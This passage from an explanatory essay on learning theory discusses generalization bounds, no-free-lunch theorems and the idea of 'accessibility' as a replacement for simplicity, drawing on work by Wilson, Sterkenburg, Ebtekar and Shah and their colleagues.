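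The size of a class of solutions and the simplicity of each solution in it are separate ideas. A small class can consist entirely of complicated solutions, and the classical theorem still applies to it. The simplicity of a solution also depends on the language used to describe it, since a solution that is short in one language can be long in another.

Wilson's bound looks like a counterexample because it gives a better guarantee for an individual network with a shorter description. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard it as essentially a form of structural risk minimization, a classical method that divides solutions into classes and can favor a simpler class even if it fits the data less well. They also argue that similar bounds give a strong guarantee only if solutions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions under the chosen prior.

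The proof supports them on the main point. The guarantee comes from favouring a small number of solutions in advance, whether or not they are simple. At most 2²⁰ solutions can have a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ or more, and the bound works because there are so few. The guarantee would be just as strong for a million extremely complicated solutions if someone gave them those high probabilities before seeing the data.

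Still, once an engineer has trained a network and measured its compressed size, the bound doesn't depend on any further assumption that the world is simple. If the network fits enough independent examples and compresses well under a code chosen beforehand, it will very probably generalize. For a large dataset with random labels, almost certainly no such network exists, and the bound doesn't explain why one exists for real images or why training finds it.

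Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill this gap. One is to assume that the world is simple, but they think this assumption is too broad to explain much. Another is to suppose that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns for a machine to find. A third is to look for structure in particular kinds of data, such as the statistical regularities among pixels in natural images. Teney and colleagues' results fit the third approach best, because the preference of ReLU networks suited image classification but not several other tasks.

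### Accessible solutions

Ebtekar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Their example uses the numbers 0 to 18, with counting returning to 0 after 18. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The rule "repeat the number" fits these examples and predicts that 0 gives 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them and predicts that 0 gives 9.

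A guarantee based on the size of a class of rules cannot justify preferring the first rule. That rule belongs to the class of linear rules, which has 361 members, but the class of cubic rules that begin with x³ − 4x² also has 361 members, so the guarantee applies equally to both. Experience with earlier problems cannot settle the choice without a further assumption either, because learning which preference to use is itself a learning problem, and the no-free-lunch result applies to it too.

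A point made by Ebtekar and colleagues qualifies Wilson's recommendation. A small class of solutions can prevent overfitting, but it may not contain a good one. A soft preference over all solutions ensures that a good fit is available, but it prevents overfitting only if the preference suits the problem. Wilson's penalized polynomial did well partly because low-order terms were useful in the test problems. A preference for low orders would work very badly for a rule such as "round down to the nearest ten", which is simple in words but not as a polynomial.

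Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. The shorter the instructions needed to obtain something from the information already at hand, the more accessible it is. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the phrase "the text of *Hamlet*" is enough for someone who knows where to find a copy. They prove that an ideal predictor that favours accessible programs can do much worse than another predictor only if the other contains information about the data that the ideal one lacks. The ideal predictor may still predict badly, but no method that people could realistically devise would do much better.

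The proof holds for a loss that scores probabilities but fails for one that counts wrong answers. No computer can run the ideal predictor, because it needs unlimited computation. Ebtekar and colleagues think current AI systems may roughly approximate it, but they call the evidence preliminary. The theorem therefore provides a standard for judging a preference, but only weak support for the idea that gradient descent has the right one.

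They suggest comparing a classifier with an ideal predictor when the classifier relies on a misleading feature, such as using the water in the background to tell water birds from land birds. If the ideal predictor would avoid the mistake with the same training data, a better algorithm might help. Otherwise, a better algorithm will not help, and engineers need to supply more information.

Shah and colleagues' datasets are simple enough to apply this test by hand. When the linear and slab features are both perfect, the data don't favour either, so an ideal predictor might also rely mainly on the linear one. In the noisy version, the linear feature gives no information about the class of one example in ten. A linear rule therefore loses one bit on each of those examples, or 0.1 bits per example on average. If a slab rule takes 50 more bits to write down, it becomes the better choice after about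 500 examples. If a network still ignores the slabs long after that, its preference for the linear feature is too strong for this problem.
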